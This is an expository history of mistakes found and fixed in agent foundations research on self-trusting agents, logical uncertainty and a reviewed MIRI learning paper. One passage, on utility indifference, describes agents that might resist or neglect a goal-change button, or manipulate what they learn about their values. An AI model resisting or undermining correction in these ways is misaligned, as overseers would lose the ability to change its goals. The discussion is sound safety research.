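Fallenstein then found a more important limitation. In the draft, the agent's axioms could not mention P. An agent using ZFC could not, for example, take a set of sentences and form the subset that it considers more likely true than false. Fallenstein proposed a condition that would lift the restriction, noticed that it was too weak, and replaced it in the same comment. Christiano at first mistook the proposal for a much riskier one about sets. After Fallenstein explained, Christiano wrote "You are completely right" and added that there was no time to change the paper just then. Fallenstein also offered a cleaner argument for the third property in the fixed-point proof, and Christiano decided to adopt it. A user called Nisan supplied a textbook reference for the version of Kakutani's theorem that the proof needs.

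Christiano also corrected a reader, Abram Demski, who had suggested that if the agent is certain that P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers, then P(φ) does lie strictly between them. Christiano replied that P(φ) might equal one of the two numbers. For example, let G be a sentence which states that P(G) is below 1. If P(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) is 1. The agent is therefore certain that P(G) is below 1, and it is wrong by less than any amount it could name.

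In another comment, Gary Drescher, who had proposed the 2010 puzzle on the closed decision theory list, asked how a UDT agent would use these probabilities. Option B pays $5. Option A pays $10 unless a particular sentence is true, and that sentence asserts that its own probability is below 10%. Its probability must be exactly 10%, so A is worth $9 on average. Drescher described an assignment of probabilities that appeared to meet every condition in the draft but gave probability 1 to the agent taking B. Fallenstein had run into a similar problem. If the agent is sure that it will not take A, the reflection principle does not constrain what it expects would happen if it did, so the spurious-proof problem recurs with probabilities in place of proofs.

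Readers kept finding mistakes in later expositions. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the draft, left the negation out of the liar sentence. One commenter quoted its version of the reflection principle, which began with "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" where the draft had strict inequalities. This change makes the principle contradictory, because a tautology has probability 1, and setting both a and b to 1 would make the agent certain that this probability is both above and below 1.

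Commenters there also questioned the draft's axioms for a coherent assignment. The first axiom states that P(x) is the sum of P(x and y) and P(x and not-y). They proposed writing the last term as P(not-y and x). Under the original wording, an assignment can depend on the order of the sentences in a conjunction, so two logically equivalent sentences can get different probabilities. The reversed wording rules this out.

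None of these faults invalidated the theorem. They are hard to trace in the paper because Christiano kept replacing the draft at the same web address. Within days it was labelled "revised March 26", and Demski found during the discussion that his copy lacked an equation other readers had. The comments are therefore the clearest record of the first version's errors. One academic bibliography lists the text only as an early draft accessed on 10 June 2013.

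### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described a different danger in a 2013 technical report, *The Procrastination Paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed. Since it trusts that version's proofs, it concludes that waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

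Fallenstein and Soares model this with the four-step derivation, making pressing the button the default action. If the agent can use the third step, it proves that waiting is as good as pressing. With only the axioms of ZFC, it cannot prove this, so it takes the default and presses. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects the agent, and any way around the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

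The paradox shows what goes wrong with an endless list of theories in which each fully trusts the next. A reader of Yudkowsky's report noticed an unstated assumption in the proof that no such list of true theories exists, namely that arithmetic can define the list. The reply was "That's true, thanks." The gap did not affect the application, since any list a program could use would meet this condition.

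In *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014), Fallenstein showed that the system of Christiano and colleagues fails in almost the same way. Researchers had hoped in 2013 that probabilities would give an agent the self-trust that proofs could not. Probabilities did give the agent more self-trust, but this also let it put off an urgent task forever. MIRI announced the report on 6 May in *New paper* (2014), together with Fallenstein and Soares's article, which the AGI-14 conference had accepted by 14 May.

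An agent in this position is certain that someone will press the button at some time, even though nobody ever does. Countable additivity, a rule of ordinary probability theory, limits this sort of error. It says that if each event in an endless list has probability 0, then the probability that at least one of them happens is also 0. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle must break this rule even where there is no button. It is certain that P(G), the probability of the sentence G from Christiano's exchange with Demski, is below 1. But P(G) is really 1, so the principle also makes the agent certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on without end. Any number below 1 must fall short of one of these thresholds, so the agent is certain that P(G) falls short of at least one, even though it gives probability 0 to each individual case.

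*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* extended the result to a successor of Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle, and may answer at random in borderline cases. Suppose each agent must press the button unless the oracle gives probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. If the oracle gave a probability below 1 to "this agent or a later one presses", it would also give a probability below 1 to "a later one presses". The present agent would then have to press, making the first statement certain, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore be certain, for every agent, that this agent or a later one will press, so no agent is required to press.

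Some readers of that post doubted that this mattered. One observed that the reasoning is an induction with no starting point, since in a universe that ends, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. Another found it hard to take infinite decision problems seriously because so many methods of reasoning fail on them. A reply argued that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A theory that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture how people reason, the reply said, and that weakens the case for relying on it elsewhere. The writer of the reply traced this argument to *Vingean Reflection*, a report by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced that January.

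As a repair, Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals for which sufficiently late events hardly matter, so that waiting forever would bring a visible loss. One commenter asked whether a flourishing civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Someone who answers no has a goal that the repair excludes.

### Results checked in-house

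P can satisfy Christiano's principle without the agent believing that it does, but an agent that is to rely on its own judgement should presumably believe this. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that an agent that satisfies the principle cannot give even a small positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle.

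The sentence G shows why certainty, at least, is impossible. The agent is certain that P(G) is below 1. If it also believed the reflection principle about itself, it would infer that it is certain P(G) is below 1. Since G is the statement that P(G) is below 1, the agent would infer that it is certain of G, and hence that P(G) is 1, which contradicts its certainty that P(G) is below 1.

The post grew out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein on a logic that would assign its own reflection principle some probability above zero. The result ended the plan for an agent to treat that principle as something it had learned, update on it, and repeat the process to gain more self-trust each time.

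Much of the surrounding mathematics had not been written up, so outsiders could read the conclusions on the forum but had no proofs to check them against. The post depends on a stronger form of the 2013 theorem, whose proof "might be shown in a future post", and mentions a companion result that was also not written up. When a reader asked whether a version with a small margin of error might survive, the answer was that Christiano probably had a proof that it would not for small enough margins, but the writer could not remember the details. A further reply gave a sketch of the idea, with a request for someone to check it and write it up and a warning that it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle.

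Yudkowsky has described another in-house catch, in which he and Fallenstein observed that the first version of "utility indifference" failed. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had proposed the method for agents whose operators might want to change their goals, for instance by pressing a button. It adds compensating utility so that the agent values the change exactly as much as no change, and therefore has no reason to prevent the button press or to bring it about. The approach also has a general weakness, because an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) later applied the idea to agents that learn their values as they go and may be tempted to manipulate what they learn, and presented an "indifferent" agent as avoiding that temptation entirely.

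### Outside logicians and the work since

The mathematician Nik Weaver responded to *Tiling Agents* in 2013 with formal systems that separate what an agent may assert from what it can prove. A commenter on the *Tiling Agents* walkthrough described how a logic of this type handles the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". The logic can refute the sentence and prove that anyone able to assert it could also assert a contradiction. But it cannot prove that nobody can assert the sentence, because that would require proving that no contradiction is assertible, which is close to what Gödel's theorem forbids. The commenter added that someone working on "the real math" should take a look.

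Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher and logician, took another approach in *How to express self-referential probability*. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which paradoxical sentences never receive a truth value. For some sentences, the language may settle only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1. Christiano's P, by contrast, gives every sentence an exact probability but leaves the agent slightly unsure what it is. Campbell-Moore also argued that principles linking a sentence to claims about its probability should use a separate truth predicate to get from the quoted sentence to the sentence itself. Both logicians were mainly disputing the choice of concepts rather than looking for errors in MIRI's theorems, and a line-by-line check of a proof would not address that choice.

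Work on self-trust has continued on a small scale. Demski, one of the readers whom Christiano corrected in 2013, became its main advocate. In *Seeking collaborators*, he defined the problem as finding properties that survive self-modification, meaning that if predecessor and successor both have them, no change the agent chooses to make will remove them. He connected this to the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. Demski had no funding for the project at the time and invited readers to support it on Patreon. He returned to the subject in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

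A 2025 theorem about such agents assumes that the agent knows exactly which choice its future self will find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a note online by June 2026, weakens this assumption by allowing some error in that knowledge. The error carries through to the conclusion without growing, so an agent that is slightly wrong would see at most a small advantage in modifying itself. For that advantage to vanish, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, in every situation its modifications might lead to. The note does not prove that any agent learns this well.

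## 2014 to 2018: conjectures about logical uncertainty refuted on a research forum

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory on 4–6 May 2015, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested that the length of a proof could separate the real consequences of an action from spurious ones. Most participants felt that this could not be right, but they repeatedly failed to find a counterexample and nicknamed the idea "The Trolljecture". Garrabrant posted it on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where Sam Eisenstat refuted it in the comments.

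### Short proofs as a test of what would have happened

Let X and Y be two sentences, such as "the agent takes both boxes" and "the opaque box is empty". Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if X, then Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if X, then not Y", then Y is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of X, meaning that Y would have been true if X had been true.

The idea is plausible because an honest proof only has to follow the world's code from the action to the payoff. A spurious proof has to show that the agent will not take the action, which usually requires reasoning about everything the agent does before it chooses.

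Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose, because a definition of "legitimate" would have solved many of the field's open problems. He suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" for the time being, so that a single pair of sentences could be a counterexample. He also didn't specify a formal system, so that nobody could refute the conjecture just by choosing an odd one.

Eisenstat wrote up the refutation in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The world's payoffs depend on the agent's action and on whether PA is consistent:

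| Action | If PA is consistent | If PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10". Otherwise it takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would pay 10. But PA has a short proof that action 1 pays 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. Then PA is consistent, because the payoff would otherwise be 0.
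2. The agent takes action 1 only if the proof it looks for exists. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it. So PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the payoff is 10.
4. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0". The supposition in step 1 is therefore compatible with PA.
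5. Now add that supposition to PA as an axiom. By steps 1 to 4, the enlarged system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means that it proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0".

PA cannot prove the opposite, that action 1 yields something other than 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the sentence the agent looks for, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own consistency.

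Garrabrant's test therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got nothing and PA would have been inconsistent. This is unacceptable, because an agent's choice cannot make arithmetic contradict itself. The problem is step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the proof that would have caused it. This is valid logic, but it is the wrong way to work out an action's consequences. Causal models avoid the mistake by cutting the links between an action and its causes before tracing its effects. Eisenstat concluded that nobody yet had a good equivalent for logic.

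Eisenstat also described an agent that searches only for proofs up to some length n, so that both statements have proofs whose lengths can be compared. The misleading proof stays short, growing only about as fast as the number of digits in n. The honest statement, that action 1 pays 10, is now provable too, because PA can prove that the agent takes action 2 by tracing its computation, and any claim about what action 1 pays then follows. But this proof must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1.

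Eisenstat's first version, in the comments, had a gap. Its agent played chicken with the universe, meaning that it took any action PA proved it would avoid. The argument assumed that PA, if consistent, could not prove that the agent avoids a given action. Benja Fallenstein objected that this seemed to require PA to be sound as well as consistent. Eisenstat agreed that the step had been "too big a jump" and filled it in. If PA proved that the agent avoids an action, the agent would take it. PA could verify that, and would then prove both that the agent takes the action and that it does not. The published version uses a simpler agent and avoids the issue.

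Eisenstat also considered whether the conjecture could be defended on the grounds that what would have happened may depend on what the person asking knows. Someone who knows only what PA proves doesn't know that PA is consistent. But that person should be unsure what action 1 would yield, and the conjecture makes them certain of the wrong answer.

### Fallenstein's example and the word "optimal"

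Fallenstein pointed out that an example from an earlier post also refuted the conjecture. The example is the choice between two prizes discussed above as a problem for the chicken rule. Action 2 always wins second prize, while action 1 wins first prize unless PA proves that the agent will not take action 1, in which case it wins nothing.

The agent, modal UDT, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn and takes the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome. PA easily proves that action 2 wins second prize, so the search never goes past second prize.

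Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that the agent does not". Suppose PA proves C. Then PA also proves that action 1 wins nothing. If the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 wins first or second prize. PA then proves two incompatible results for action 1, so PA proves that the agent does not take it. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out the same reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. The agent therefore wins only second prize, though an agent that took action 1 without any reasoning would have won first prize.

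The example also exposed a flawed definition in an earlier post by Fallenstein, which had proved that modal UDT acts optimally whenever PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. That condition holds here, yet the agent takes the worse prize. The theorem is correct, but it defines "optimal" by the outcomes PA proves for each action, and the outcome PA proves for action 1 is misleading. In some other problems where modal UDT does badly, PA proves no outcome for an action, which at least alerts the designer, but this example gives no such warning.

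Fallenstein wrote in one place that stronger axioms would not help the agent and in another that the proof covered only PA. The second statement is correct. Suppose the agent has the extra axiom that PA is consistent. If PA proved that the agent does not take action 1, the agent could trivially prove that action 1 wins first prize. It checks this first, so it would take action 1. PA could then also prove that the agent takes action 1, so PA would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out. The agent can therefore prove that action 1 wins first prize, so it takes action 1.

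### A revival and a second refutation

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, which grew out of conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, revived the conjecture after a later workshop. It proposed adding what people actually believe, such as the consistency of PA, to the assumption that the agent takes the action. These assumptions may contradict each other, in which case every statement can be proved from them, but some proofs are still shorter than others. A statement scores close to 1 if its proof is much shorter than the proof of its negation.

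This handles Eisenstat's example. If PA is consistent and the agent takes action 1, the payoff of 10 follows in a few lines from the world's code. Any proof of a different payoff seems to need Gödel's second theorem, which makes it longer. The post's author was "not very confident" in the new conjecture but hoped that a counterexample would at least be instructive. Eisenstat found one, and the author added a note at the top of the post saying that this version had failed too.

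Researchers continued to use proof length to define counterfactuals, but dropped the claim that it matches people's intuitions. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

### Demski's prior over sentences

Much of the forum's work on logical uncertainty started from *Logical Prior Probability*, a 2012 conference paper by Demski. Demski's procedure builds a random theory one sentence at a time. It draws sentences at random, favoring short ones, and discards any that contradict the sentences already chosen. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears in the theory. A provable sentence never contradicts the others, so it eventually appears and has probability 1. No program can tell in general that a set of sentences is free of contradictions, but a long enough search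 will find any that exist, so a program can approach the right probabilities by searching for longer and longer.

The paper itself named one limitation, which is that a reasoner's probability for a general rule need not approach 1 as it sees more examples of the rule. The prior is also bad at using statistics. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* gives the example of a property that holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100. Someone who knew this would give an arbitrary number in that range a 90% chance of having the property, but Demski's prior gives about 50%.

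Another criticism is that a reasoner using Demski's prior cannot update on Peano arithmetic (PA). PA's principle of induction is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that a formula can express. Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the prior treats these axioms independently, so the probability that all of them are true is zero. Updating on PA would therefore require dividing by zero.

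This criticism holds for a language with only the symbols of arithmetic, in which no consistent finite set of sentences implies every induction axiom. But the language in Demski's paper has an unlimited supply of spare symbols. One of them can stand for "is a true sentence of arithmetic", and a single long sentence can state the rules for truth and say that every induction axiom is true. The random process might choose that sentence first, so all the axioms together have a tiny but positive probability.

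Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant developed a modified prior, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes. It samples programs that list sentences, and a short program can list all the induction axioms. But the modification introduced a new problem, according to *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*. Suppose the reasoner observes a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Programs that predict every flip lose weight quickly, because many of them get a flip wrong. After 1,000 flips, even the group with the best odds keeps only about one part in 2^881 of its original weight. A program that makes no predictions for the first 1,000 flips can't be ruled out by them. Its only penalty is for the code that specifies the number 1,000, which takes a few dozen bits at most. Such programs therefore dominate the next prediction, even though they contain no information about the coin's bias.

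The post's author called this a proof sketch "with a hole at the end". It did not rule out that programs that predict only some of the flips might keep the prior from failing, though the author thought this very unlikely.

Demski's paper had rejected using the universal prior, a standard weighting of bit sequences by the programs that produce them. Another forum member revived this approach, but Vanessa Kowalski found a crucial error in the argument. The member added a note at the top of the post, crediting Kowalski and asking people to read the post only as a historical document, and left the rest unchanged.

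### Sawin's theorem did not correct a published claim

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Demski proposed changing the prior so that it would learn general rules from examples. The change resembled the Gaifman condition, under which the probability that every number has a property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Will Sawin, then at Princeton, showed that this leads to bad results.

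In *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013), a mailing-list thread, Demski explained the basic difficulty. If a reasoner who satisfies the full condition learns all the simple facts of arithmetic, such as 2 + 2 = 4, its probabilities converge to the truth for every statement that all numbers have some checkable property. The same argument then applies to statements with two layers of "all" and "some", then three, and so on, until the reasoner is right about all of arithmetic. No program can approximate such a reasoner.

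Sawin proved that even much weaker conditions lead a reasoner to disbelieve some true statements. Suppose a computable reasoner becomes certain of true statements of the form "every number has property Q" as the examples accumulate, and also meets some plausible coherence conditions. Then there are short true statements of the form "for every number n there is a number m such that…" to which it gives arbitrarily low probability in the long run.

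The theorem ruled out a proposal that Demski had made at the workshop. It did not correct the 2012 paper, which already stated that the prior lacked the property in question. Sawin and Demski wrote up the result that month, but MIRI did not release the report until December 2014. In August 2013, Demski was unsure whether the result was new. LessWrong readers compared it with a 1982 paper by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir and thought it was probably new, because that paper deals with probabilities too complex for any formula of arithmetic to define.

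Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper that started the thread, replied that the paper's prior was a gold standard for learning from examples and that nobody had meant it to be computable. He said he knew of no other method that handled general rules correctly. Hutter and Demski agreed on the mathematics but wanted the prior for different purposes.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, gave a full proof of the point about the Gaifman condition, using the same induction. They also showed that a prior that respects everything PA proves is at best computable in the limit, as Demski's is. A program can produce estimates that converge to the prior's probabilities, but it cannot compute how close each estimate is. They cite Gaifman and Snir but nothing from MIRI or the forum.

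### How to mislead a mathematician with true theorems

By May 2016, Demski had posted *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, which proves that someone can push a certain kind of reasoner's beliefs up and down forever by showing it only true theorems. The simplest version is mainly Garrabrant's. The reasoner's probabilities must be computable and respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and it must give every theorem of PA a probability above 0. When it sees a proof of a theorem, it updates on that theorem by Bayes' rule.

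Suppose the troll wants to lower the probability of a sentence S. Logicians have long known that no program can separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes. If the reasoner, assuming S, gave every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%, a program could use those probabilities to separate them. So there must be a theorem T that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely, assuming S.

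The troll then proves "if S, then T", which is a theorem because T is. The reasoner rules out the cases in which S is true and T is false, which make up at least half of S's probability, and keeps all the cases in which S is false. The odds of S therefore fall by at least half. If S started at 50%, it falls to 33% or less, and after ten such theorems it is below 0.1%. The troll pushes S back up with theorems of the form "if not S, then T".

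Similarly, in Demski's example, a person who learns about the Banach–Tarski paradox, a strange consequence of the axiom of choice, may come to doubt the axiom. The trick works on any sentence the reasoner has not yet seen proved or refuted, so a troll can make the reasoner almost certain of something that later turns out to be false. Demski worried less about trolls than about a reasoner misleading itself by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

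Demski preferred a reasoner that updates on "T is provable" instead of T, so that it would learn new theorems in a way its earlier self would endorse. The post proves that a troll can mislead this reasoner too. Someone at MIRI suggested that the real problem was that the reasoner ignored where its information came from. For example, a person guessing the mix of colours in a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the balls they see were picked at random. Demski had not found a good way to model this.

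### Eisenstat's way out

Eisenstat found one, which Demski presented on 23 January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The construction is close to Demski's prior from 2012. It gives every sentence a positive chance of selection, draws sentences one at a time, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones in a way that a truth table would reveal. A program can check for contradictions of this limited kind, so it can compute the probabilities to any accuracy.

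The new step is to have the reasoner treat the sequence as the order in which it will receive theorems. If the fifth theorem to arrive is T, the reasoner updates on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is T", which carries more information than T alone.

The reasoner is still Bayesian, its probabilities are computable, and it gives every theorem a positive probability. Eisenstat dropped only the assumption that it updates on the theorem alone, or on only the fact that the theorem is provable. After any number of announcements, the reasoner is still uncertain which sentence will be announced next. If S has a 1% chance of selection on each draw and "not S" has a 0.5% chance, then S keeps a probability between 1% and 99.5% until the announcements settle it, whichever theorems are chosen.

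The probabilities also converge. Among the sentences that the announcements will never settle, some finite set covers nearly all the chance of drawing such a sentence. The announcements can reveal only finitely many logical relations among the sentences in this set, so eventually they have revealed them all, and later theorems hardly affect the probabilities. The final probabilities depend on which sentences the reasoner hears, not on their order. If it eventually hears every theorem of PA, it ends up with coherent probabilities over the ways of completing PA. One reader, who at first could not follow a step in this argument, wrote a more careful proof of it, then saw why the original step worked but posted the new proof anyway.

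The protection is weak for long sentences because their chance of selection is tiny, so a troll can still move their probabilities almost all the way to 0 or 1. Another reader disliked having to single out a finite set of sentences for protection, since PA has many infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike.

Demski added a link to Eisenstat's solution near the top of the earlier post. The post's theorems still hold for the reasoners they describe, but its title, which Demski had offered as an informal aid to intuition, still refers to all mathematicians.

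## 2016: a funder commissions reviews and one reviewer finds gaps in a proof

Everyone who corrected a result on the research forum had chosen to read it. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker deciding how much money to give MIRI, commissioned outsiders to read MIRI's recent work and answer a list of questions about it. Open Philanthropy had found the work hard to judge, because it did not always fit an academic subfield and few people clearly had the right background to assess it. It asked for results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five:

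- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", Fallenstein and Kumar's conference paper on a proof assistant
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft
- "Inductive Coherence", first circulated as "Uniform Coherence"
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"
- a result on logical induction that nobody had yet written up

At the request of the funder, Open Philanthropy, the selection favoured work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional hire would probably produce, and to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on, since he was now one of its four technical advisers. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four reviewed each written paper.

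Open Philanthropy also recruited eight external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. By its own account, three papers had two external reviewers each and the HOL paper had one, which adds up to seven reviews, one fewer than the number of reviewers. No external reviewer saw the logical induction result, because MIRI wanted it kept confidential at the time. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, and each of them wrote a review.

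The public record is Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which contains five external reviews and four by advisers and covers only the three finished papers. One adviser did not give permission to publish. External reviewers used a form to assess whether each paper addressed its questions "in a logically defensible way", how new and significant its results were, and how hard they would be for someone else to derive. The form did not include a line-by-line check of the proofs.

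### What the unbounded-delays paper claims

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) wanted a program that could learn from the results of many small computations to predict the results of ones too large to run. For example, it might predict whether the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and later digits of π are 7s. Each answer takes longer to arrive than the last, so the program has to make more and more predictions while it waits for each answer.

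The program, called EvOp, consults a list of forecasters and must choose which to follow. The obvious method, following whichever has lost least so far, fails when results are long delayed. Suppose the forecasters predict one coin toss once, a second toss 10 times, a third 100 times and a fourth 1,000 times, and learn each result only after making all their predictions about it. Each prediction loses the square of its error. A forecaster who always gives heads a 50% chance loses 0.25 each time, and nobody can do better on average. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses 0 or 1 each time.

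If the first two tosses land tails and the third lands heads, then after 111 predictions the gambler has lost 11 points and the cautious forecaster has lost 27.75. If the fourth lands tails, the gambler's losses rise to 1,011 and the forecaster's to 277.75. The lead keeps changing because each toss counts for more than all the earlier ones combined.

EvOp compares each pair of forecasters on a much shorter list of test predictions. It finds a prediction on which the two clearly disagree, waits for the outcome, and only then looks for the next disagreement. Each coin now counts at most once, so a lucky toss can't wipe out the gambler's earlier losses. EvOp then follows the forecaster that does best in its least favourable comparison.

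The main theorem concerns any part of the sequence on which one of the forecasters is Bayes-optimal, meaning that its predictions always have the lowest expected loss given the observations so far and that the outcomes it predicts eventually become known. On that part of the sequence, the difference between EvOp's loss and the optimal forecaster's shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no guarantee about a forecaster that is good but not optimal. The authors also give bounds on how long this takes, but write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement".

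### The objections to Lemma 7

The proof depends on a lemma that the optimal forecaster's score against its rivals never gets arbitrarily bad. This was Lemma 7 in the version sent out for review and is Lemma 1 in the text dated 7 September 2016. One external reviewer found several steps in the lemma's proof that did not follow.

The proof defines two sets of observations for each test. For the kth test, G_k contains every observation up to the moment of the prediction, and H_k contains every observation up to the moment the outcome arrives. If there are fewer than k tests, both contain every observation ever made. The proof requires the rival's expected advantage on each test to be zero given G_k.

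The reviewer objected that G_k contains more information than the observations in it. The number of tests is random, and someone who notices that G_k is not the complete record learns something about that number. According to the reviewer, they learn that there are more than k tests. This would matter if, for example, the kth test were a coin toss and the two forecasters would disagree again only if it landed tails. Knowing there was another test would then reveal that the toss landed tails, so 50% would no longer be the best prediction.

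Another objection concerned an inequality that limits how far a rival can get ahead by luck. For any number M fixed in advance, the chance that the rival's lead reaches M is at most e^(−bM), where b is a constant. But the proof replaced M with an expression containing the number of tests completed so far, which is random.

A die roll illustrates what can go wrong. For any whole number M from 1 to 6, the chance of rolling at least M is (7 − M)/6, so the chance of rolling at least 5 is 1/3. Now let M be whatever the die shows. The roll is always at least as large as itself, so the true probability is 1. But if the die shows 5, the formula still gives 1/3.

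To repair the proof, the reviewer suggested applying the inequality separately for each possible number of tests and adding up the results. This works because the threshold the rival must reach rises the longer it waits. If the chance of reaching the threshold is at most 1% after no tests, 0.5% after one, 0.25% after two and so on, the chance of ever reaching it is at most 2%.

The proof also relied on the unproven assumption that the snapshots form a Markov chain, meaning that once the latest snapshot is known, the earlier ones don't help predict the next. The reviewer wasn't sure the proof needed this assumption and thought standard results about fair games could replace it. Similar problems affected Lemma 8, which states that a forecaster that keeps disagreeing with the optimal one gets a worse and worse score. The reviewer concluded that the validity of the results "cannot be established",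 but suspected the proof could be fixed "with considerable effort".

### What the correction fixed

Soares agreed with the reviewer in September that the proof was "a bit lax". He said that Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, had uploaded clarifications confirming what the snapshots depend on and that they form a Markov chain, and that the authors had added them to the arXiv version. The revision is dated 7 September 2016, a day after MIRI announced the grant.

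A footnote in the revised text calls the earlier definition of G_k "somewhat ill-defined", adds the time of the test to the snapshot, and notes that this time can be worked out from the observations alone. This is enough to answer the objection about the leak, though the footnote doesn't explain why. If G_k is not the complete record, it follows only that a kth test takes place. Anyone with the observations up to that test could learn this by rerunning EvOp's procedure, but they still wouldn't know whether there will be another test. For the snapshots as the September text defines them, the reviewer's "more than k" should have been "at least k", so G_k does not leak the existence of a further test.

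The September text only partly tidies up the inequality. Its threshold contains a fixed number of tests, as the reviewer recommended, but the rival's lead is still measured over the random number of tests. The inequality still holds for a random number of tests as long as the threshold is fixed. The proof shows that a certain exponential of the lead behaves like the wealth of a gambler who never gets a favourable bet. If such a gambler starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, no matter when the betting stops.

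The text still asserts the Markov property without proving it, but the proof is short. Each snapshot contains all the observations in the earlier ones, so the earlier ones add no information.

The published proof still contains the fault in Lemma 8, now Lemma 2. The lemma's proof bounds a probability, which is a fixed number, by an expression that contains the random number of tests completed by a certain time. A reader can repair this by proving the bound for each fixed number of tests and then letting that number grow. None of the four objections refutes the theorem, but the published proof does not fully answer them.

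The September text also has two slips that none of the published reviews mention. The printed procedure for listing tests outputs the time when an outcome arrived instead of the time of the prediction. Taken literally, it would compare forecasters on predictions they might agree on, though the surrounding explanation makes the intention clear. The theorem about EvOp's speed applies a function "log p" times, where p is a probability. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the number of times should be log(1/p).

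The paper describes a 2013 study by Joulani, György and Szepesvári as assuming bounded delays. The same reviewer pointed out that the study's main theorem also covers unbounded delays, and gives useful guarantees if they grow slowly enough. Soares's reply does not address this, and the September text repeats the description twice. A later passage in that text credits the study with better bounds for delays that are "finite in expectation", which can be unbounded.

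### What the other reviewers made of the same paper

The second external reviewer complained of "hand-waving" and wanted tighter proofs, but did not identify a faulty step. The reviewer specifically doubted the coin example, which the paper uses to show that a forecaster's regret, meaning how much more it has lost than the best forecaster in hindsight, is a bad measure when delays are unbounded. The reviewer believed that the cautious forecaster's average regret would vanish in expectation.

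That depends on whether you average before or after picking the best forecaster. On average, the cautious forecaster loses 0.25 points per prediction and each gambler loses 0.5, so the cautious forecaster beats any gambler chosen in advance. But the paper's definition picks the best forecaster in hindsight before averaging. Suppose one gambler always says heads and another always says tails. After each toss, one of them has just been right on about nine-tenths of all the predictions so far and has lost at most 0.1 points per prediction overall. The cautious forecaster is always at least 0.15 points per prediction behind that gambler, so the example works as intended.

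This reviewer also thought the main result was that EvOp finishes its calculations in finite time, but the theorem is about convergence to the best predictions. Soares still called the review "quite good" and agreed with "pretty much all of it".

The two external reviewers disagreed about how hard the results were to reproduce and about the prior work. The one who found the gaps thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The first reviewer listed several earlier papers on delayed feedback, some of which allow unbounded delays, while the second knew of no papers that allow them.

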